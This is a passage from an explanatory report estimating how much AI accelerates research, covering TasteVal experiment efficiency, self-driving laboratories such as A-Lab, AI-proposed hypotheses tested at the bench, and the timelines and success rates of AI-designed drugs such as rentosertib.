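The chip was no faster for the AI than for the experts, and the experiments ran one after another, so the waiting time Opus 5.5 saved came entirely from better choices. This is direct evidence that better choices can reduce the experimental work needed for a result, as Amodei and Yudkowsky expect. The multiplier doesn't exactly count experiments, because a researcher can also save chip time by running smaller ones or stopping them early.

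Extra thinking also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the difference could be due to chance. In its written reasoning, the model often predicted an experiment's result and listed the conditions for stopping it.

An accurate prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. A naive forecast assumes each score will equal the one before. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the naive forecast and that limit. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

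### From chips to cells

For a biology project with six 12-month rounds of tests, cutting the testing time by a factor of 2.3 would reduce it from 72 months to 31. The actual saving would probably be smaller, for several reasons.

Scoring a result in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes, and the score the researchers saw was a good guide to the final one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, it would be only slightly more efficient than the experts. That comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because the experts could still see their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. But a biologist testing a compound on cells is in a similar position to a researcher with no score, because she cannot see how patients would respond.

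Experiments on living things are also noisy, and Claude Fable 5.1 handled noise less well than people did. The best experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In biology, a researcher who mistakes noise for progress could waste months on the next round of experiments.

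The AI systems also succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. None of the 540 final answers that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' answers didn't either, so the study does not show that people are more original. It also cannot show how AI would do on a problem that needs a new idea.

The systems also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for random choice. This is weaker evidence than TasteVal about the value of AI's choices, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

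An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time, while an expert's cost $9,123. Biology has one advantage, because when a test takes three weeks and costs thousands of dollars, a laboratory can afford far more AI thinking before each round than Jaffe and Sherburn used. Savings like those in TasteVal seem plausible for laboratory tests that are quick and reliable and measure what researchers care about, but much less likely when the outcome that matters is years away.

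### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. People set the goal, such as a stronger alloy, and decide which ingredients and conditions the software may try. The software predicts how each untested experiment would turn out and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks an experiment, often using Bayesian optimization, which balances testing conditions that look promising against testing those whose predictions are uncertain. Robots prepare and run the experiment, and instruments measure the result. The software analyses the measurement, updates its predictions and picks the next experiment.

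*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces this design to Eve, a robot scientist that screened possible drugs. An earlier machine, Adam, tested hypotheses about yeast genes. A laboratory is self-driving only if its results determine what happens next, so robots that just follow a list of instructions are not enough.

### A-Lab

A-Lab, led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, makes inorganic powders such as possible battery materials. In its first reported run, in 2023, it tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, baked them and measured how the products scattered X-rays, which depends on how their atoms are arranged. If less than half of a product was the intended compound, the software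 could suggest another recipe.

The laboratory tested 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and the team reported making 41 of the 58 compounds. The laboratory gained speed by using several furnaces and working through the night, but each powder still needed hours of baking. Learning from failed attempts played a fairly small part, since the initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds and the software found the other six by revising failed recipes.

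Other chemists soon disputed the results. In 2024 a group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that the laboratory had made no new materials at all. In many of the predicted compounds, two kinds of metal atom occupy separate, regular positions. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which the same atoms are mixed at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and A-Lab's software had not told them apart reliably. Ceder's team accepted that people could analyse the patterns better but defended the run as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do. The journal Nature later corrected the paper, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

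The robots finished in 17 days, but chemists argued for far longer about what the robots had made. Better AI might have prevented much of this dispute, since the weakest step was interpreting data the laboratory had already collected. Some cases might also have needed more careful measurements.

By 2026 A-Lab had a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, and the lab could also test how well battery materials conduct ions. Scientific American puts its speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher but does not explain how this was measured. The team was also installing a furnace that tracks reactions as they happen. Until then, researchers knew only what went into the oven and what came out. Seeing when a failed recipe went wrong could reduce the number of rounds needed. People still have to deal with jammed racks and spilled samples, and a graduate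 student gets a message if the robots stop at night.

Ceder believes speed also changes how researchers think. He says they lose interest when they wait three months for an answer, and ask different questions when they get one quickly.

### Acceleration factors

Researchers use the acceleration factor to compare a self-driving laboratory with another way of choosing experiments:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the automated method

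The factor compares how many experiments each method needs to reach the same result. If a reference method needs 120 experiments to find a good enough alloy and the automated laboratory needs 20, the factor is 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a 2025 review of published comparisons by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, also found a median factor of 6. The factor tended to be higher when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust, because undirected searching becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows.

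The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the reference method. Many use random choices or a fixed grid, which a good chemist would easily beat. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes a comparison with human experts that Paul Raccuglia and colleagues published in 2016. They trained a model on old laboratory records, including failed reactions, and used it to choose conditions for making crystals. Its choices worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions chosen using human expertise. The model therefore needed an average of 1.12 attempts per success instead of 1.28, an improvement by a factor of only 1.14.

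TasteVal's compute multiplier is a similar ratio, with chip time in place of the number of experiments.

| Comparison | Reference method | Reduction in experimental work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving laboratories, 2025 review | Often random choices or a grid | 6 times (median) |
| Opus 5.5 in TasteVal, 2026 | Best expert attempt on each problem | 2.3 times |
| Crystal-making conditions, 2016 | Human expertise | 1.14 times |

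These three figures come from very different kinds of work, but they suggest that an acceleration factor measured against random choices is a poor guide to how much time a laboratory with skilled staff would save.

A high factor may not save any calendar time either. Suppose each experiment takes a day and a laboratory can run 40 at once. A random search with 120 experiments would finish in three days. An automated laboratory that needs only 20 experiments, but runs them in four batches of five so that the results of each batch can guide the next, would take four days. It would use far less material and equipment but finish a day later. Choosing experiments well saves the most time when a laboratory can run only a few at once, or when even a huge batch would be unlikely to contain the answer.

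Automation companies disagree about whether to run more experiments or choose better ones. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences says that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" and that brute force produces only slightly better drugs. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, wants more accurate laboratory models of disease so that fewer experiments fail. He also warns against training AI on whatever old data are available, because AlphaFold succeeded with an unusually large and carefully checked dataset.

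### Laboratories run by AI agents

In early 2026 OpenAI connected one of its models to a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make proteins more cheaply using the machinery of cells without growing the cells themselves. The model chose mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next set. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40 percent below a published benchmark.

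OpenAI reported that once the model could read papers and search the web, it beat the benchmark in three rounds over two months. Each round took almost three weeks, although reactions like these take only hours, so most of the time must have been spent on other things, such as preparing plates, obtaining ingredients and waiting for equipment. Better organisation could shorten much of this. Ginkgo had also avoided one of the usual delays in biology by choosing a process that doesn't require growing cells.

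Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, describe a laboratory they are building for 3D-printed metals. It will print, cut, heat and measure each sample, and an AI agent will choose what to print next. Hur and Lee want the agent to reduce the number of rounds by combining published knowledge with earlier results and rejecting designs that the equipment cannot make. They also want it to reduce the cost of each round by using cheap measurements to predict expensive ones and ordering an expensive measurement only when the prediction is uncertain.

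A quick hardness test can often predict how much pulling force a metal will withstand. The prediction fails if the metal contains hidden pores, which weaken it without affecting the hardness test. Surrogate endpoints in medicine have the same weakness, as when fluoride made bones denser but not stronger. An engineer, however, can pull a doubtful sample apart the same day. Hur and Lee have no results yet.

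Hur and Lee also mention a problem that faster robots would not solve. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results they gave to AI agents, and the agents' next choices did not change. The agents had been relying on what they already knew and ignoring the experiments. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this fault would gain nothing from extra rounds of experiments. Hur and Lee therefore plan to pass every result through a statistical model so that they can measure how much each result affects the next choice.

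### AI proposals tested at the bench

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about ten years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matters because bacteria can share antibiotic resistance in similar ways. They found that the DNA packs itself into a shell and then takes tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked Google's Co-Scientist the same question, and two days later it ranked their explanation first.

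The team said that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years. But they had worked for several of the ten years on experiments to prove it, and those would still have been necessary. If the experiments took up half of the ten years, an instant hypothesis would have made the project twice as fast. Co-Scientist also had an important clue from earlier experiments, because the team had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses.

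In 2025 researchers used Robin, an AI system from FutureHouse, to look for a new treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. It proposed drugs, which people tested on cells. After one compound worked, Robin analysed the results, suggested an experiment to find out why, and proposed more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

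Robin's searches and analyses take hours at most, but the project took about ten weeks from the first idea to a finished paper. Growing and treating the cells took much of that time, so making Robin ten times faster would hardly have shortened the project. Robin probably saved more time by proposing a promising drug, ripasudil, within two rounds than by working quickly. But the researchers had measured only how well cells in a dish cleared away waste, and they did not know whether ripasudil would slow vision loss in patients.

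## Medicines designed with AI in human trials

The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico went from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months. If its current schedule holds, human trials and review will take almost nine years, slightly longer than for a typical drug.

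### How Insilico designed rentosertib

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software was used to find a target. The software combined molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, grants and trial records. The search covered only kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and favoured ones that few companies had pursued. TNIK ranked first. Earlier research had linked it to several processes that cause scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for IPF.

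Insilico had tested its method by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they picked targets that drug companies later pursued. The test shows that the models can predict which targets companies will pursue, but many such targets fail in patients.

A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape researchers already knew. Chemists made some of them and tested how well they blocked the enzyme. The first rounds produced strong blockers, but these dissolved poorly, and liver tests suggested that the body would clear them too quickly. The team needed more rounds of design and testing to arrive at rentosertib.

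Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its programmes now reach a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, and that chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about such figures because they come from the industry itself. It puts the cost of getting rentosertib to the candidate stage at about $150,000, while Santoro (2026) gives $2.6 million.

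### The phase 2a result

Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and patients could keep taking their existing IPF drugs, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The main endpoint was safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups.

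The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

Each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives a margin of error from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. These two groups differed by about 119 ml, with a margin of error of about 130 ml either way, roughly calculated from these ranges. The result is encouraging but could still be due to chance. Results for patients' quality of life were mostly inconclusive.

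Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who did not work on the trial, raised another doubt in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* (Saintsing). Rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking either of the two standard drugs, and he said he would want to know why before starting a larger trial. He also noted that Insilico had used the same kinds of data and animal models as the rest of the field, whose drugs have mostly failed in later trials.

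### Years before and during the trials

The table combines dates from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* with the schedule in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico Medicine first tested the drug in humans in November 2021, giving a tiny amount to eight healthy volunteers in Australia. The company announced that the first phase 3 patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from then if all goes well, which fits the schedule.

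| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Candidate to first human dose | February 2021 to November 2021 | 9 |
| First human dose to start of phase 2a | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Gap before phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3, up to first results | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 |
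| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 |
| Total | August 2019 to September 2030 | 133 |

The starting date is approximate. Counting back 18 months from when the candidate was chosen gives August 2019, but Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019.

If traditional methods take 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate, Insilico saved 12 to 30 months. Without that saving, the programme would have taken 145 to 163 months, so AI made it about 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. Eliminating the 18 months Insilico took to reach a candidate would make the programme only another 1.16 times faster.

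The trials and review account for 106 of the 133 months. That is 8.8 years, compared with the median of 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found for new drugs. Zhavoronkov said that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Waiting for the drug to act takes up less than half of this time. Patients take it for 12 weeks in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase 3, about 15 months in total. Insilico expects to spend 26 months recruiting 320 patients for phase 3 at about 50 sites, or about one patient per site every four months. The gap between the two trials was almost as long as this recruitment period. When the phase 2a results came in, the company planned to discuss a longer phase 2b trial with regulators. By 2025 it intended to start phase 3 that year, but the first patient did not join until September 2026.

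Rentosertib is therefore good evidence that faster design saves only a modest share of the total time. It is much weaker evidence that biology determines how long trials take, because better recruitment and a shorter gap could have saved years without changing how long participants took the drug.

### Success rates

AI could also bring drugs to patients sooner by reducing the number that fail. The best-known figures come from a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 by December 2023 had succeeded. This is a success rate of 88 percent, compared with the 60 percent that Sertkaya and Berger estimate for drugs in general.

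About 40 percent of the drugs succeeded in phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes this as better than an industry average of 29 percent, but Santoro treats 40 percent as normal for the industry. About ten completed trials are too few to show whether the drugs do better than average. If four out of ten drugs succeed, the true success rate could be from about 12 to 74 percent. For the phase 1 result of 21 out of 24, the range is about 68 to 97 percent, so the advantage in that phase is less likely to be luck.

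The high phase 1 success rate may still have causes other than better design. Before 2020, most AI drugs in trials were existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and researchers often already knew they were safe in people. A count of completed trials also leaves out programmes that stalled, and a start-up with a single drug has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre phase 1 result. Young programmes, however, can look worse than they are, because a trial that researchers stop early for harm produces a result sooner than one that runs to the end.

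BCG estimated that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. The estimate assumes that AI drugs succeed in phase 3 at the historical rate, because hardly any AI drugs had reached that phase.

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 comparison is fairer because it compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies. Roland reports that 75 percent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than the others, and that the two groups did about equally well in phase 2. He argues that if companies were using AI only to rush weak drugs into trials, more of those drugs would fail in phase 2. This is a good argument, but the sample was small, and companies that use AI may differ from others in their funding or in the diseases they choose.

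If the improvement is real and raises phase 1 success from 60 to 75 percent, with no other change, about 16 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 12 or 13. For a company that tests one drug at a time, the average wait would fall from the 39 years calculated earlier to about 36. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would shorten the wait much more.

Santoro says AI might help in phase 1 because whether the body tolerates a molecule depends largely on chemistry, which AI can learn from large amounts of data. It might not help in phase 2 because researchers understand much less about the biology that determines whether blocking the target helps patients. In the IQVIA group, most programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, so the phase 2 results provide little evidence of how well AI chooses targets.

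### What counts as an AI drug

"AI-discovered" has no official definition, and the FDA's approval records do not show whether a company used AI. The label covers drugs like rentosertib, for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule, and drugs for which AI only helped screen compounds or plan trials.

Counts of AI drugs vary widely. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, found 117 that had entered human trials, from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Many of the other drugs were still in their first trial, so these figures are not success rates.

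IntuitionLabs also cites a count of more than 173 programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) says AI companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into trials by late 2023. The count of two dozen may include only the 24 molecules that had finished phase 1. If so, the number of programmes slightly more than doubled rather than rising sevenfold.

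The definition affects whether an AI drug has passed phase 3. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The pill's designers relied on software from Schrödinger that predicts how molecules bind, largely from physics, and people disagree about whether that software counts as AI.

AI seems to help companies produce more candidates. Insilico has nominated 31, of which 13 have permission to enter human trials and one has reached phase 3. More candidates lead to more approved drugs only if companies can afford to test them and find enough patients.

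### Failures and discontinued drugs

The British company Exscientia developed what many people consider the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The early research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Trials began in January 2020, and Exscientia's partner Sumitomo abandoned the drug in 2022, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*.

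BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not significantly reduce itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but a blood marker that the drug was supposed to lower went up. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in phase 1. Companies dropped other drugs at least partly for commercial reasons. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, was cutting costs when it dropped a drug it had acquired from Exscientia.

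In a mid-stage trial of Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, the abnormal areas shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent of those on a placebo. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the trial showed the drug was safe but gave little evidence that it worked. The early sign of benefit did not last, and Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week result could also fade, which is a good reason to follow phase 3 patients for a year.

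These cases show that a well-made molecule can still fail because its designers chose the wrong target. They don't show that drugs designed with AI are worse, since ordinary drugs fail for the same reasons.

Companies can reduce that risk by choosing a target that has already worked. Generate:Biomedicines used AI to engineer an asthma antibody that blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug also blocks. The new antibody stays in the body much longer, so patients should need fewer injections. It started phase 3 in December 2025, based on phase 1 data from 96 patients. The company's chief executive said it had reached phase 3 within four years, compared with seven for rentosertib. Earlier trials had probably already shown much of what a phase 2 trial would have tested. If the antibody is approved, patients will get a more convenient treatment sooner, but for a disease that already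 has treatments.

### How much sooner checkpoint drugs could have arrived

Immune checkpoint drugs are among the most important cancer treatments of recent decades. They are antibodies that block proteins restraining T cells, so the T cells can attack tumours. Teslo estimates that AI protein design would have brought them forward by only about a year.

The history of ipilimumab, the first of these drugs, makes that plausible. In 1996 James Allison and his colleagues reported that blocking the protein CTLA-4 helped mice reject tumours. Human trials of ipilimumab began in 2000, and the FDA approved it in 2011. Cutting one year from those fifteen would have made the process about 1.07 times as fast.

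But this estimate covers only the design of the antibody. Researchers identified CTLA-4 in 1987, and Allison later struggled to interest companies in blocking it. An AI system that recognised the idea's importance might have saved several years, as it might have with Karikó and Weissman's work on mRNA.

Better reasoning might also have improved the trials. Some patients' tumours grew before they shrank, so the usual early measurements missed part of the benefit, and the developers eventually made survival the main endpoint of the decisive trial. A good researcher could have guessed that an immune response would take time to shrink a tumour, but doctors still had to treat patients to find out how often tumours grew first, and then wait to see how long the patients lived. Teslo's estimate is therefore reasonable for protein design but too low as a limit for AI in general.

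### AI in running trials

OpenAI's paper calls trials the real bottleneck in drug development. It lists ways AI could help, including finding eligible patients, designing trials, monitoring safety and predicting which treatment groups are likely to fail. It cites an estimate that such tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20 percent. For rentosertib, 20 percent of the time from first human dose to phase 3 results would be about 19 months, slightly more than Insilico would save by finding the target and designing the molecule instantly.

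The 20 percent is a projection, and AI is now used mostly for other work. OpenAI estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, about three-quarters of them to find and compare research papers. The paper also argues that AI's largest effect may come from helping specialists understand neighbouring fields. This could have helped someone like Luigi Warren, who nearly missed the solution to his mRNA problem, but trials would still need to recruit patients.

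Some direct evidence on recruitment comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston, where staff searched for patients to join a heart failure study. An AI tool read the medical records of about half of nearly 4,500 possible participants, and staff checked its suggestions. They screened the other half by hand. Staff enrolled 35 patients from the AI half and 19 from the other, according to results JAMA published in 2025.

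If Insilico could nearly double its recruitment rate in the same way, it would save about a year in phase 3. The gain would probably be smaller, because IPF is much rarer than heart failure, with about seven new cases a year for every 100,000 Americans. A hospital has many suitable heart failure patients whom busy staff might overlook, but a better search would probably find fewer extra patients with IPF.

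AI can also improve measurement. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps doctors assess liver disease in trials. More consistent assessments could let researchers detect a benefit with fewer patients, although the patients' livers would take just as long to respond.

Drug companies also have practical problems with their data. Bain's *How to break through pharma’s innovation bottleneck with AI* reports that they analyse only about 20 percent of clinical trial data, and that 47 percent of the companies in a survey named the state of their data as a leading obstacle to wider use of AI. Bain expects AI to assist the people who run trials rather than run trials by itself.

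These tools have not yet shortened drug development across the industry. Trials and the gaps between them both grew longer in 2025. AI may have prevented an even larger increase, but industry averages cannot show this. Companies could test whether a recruitment tool helps by introducing it at randomly chosen trial sites and comparing how quickly those sites and the others enrol patients.
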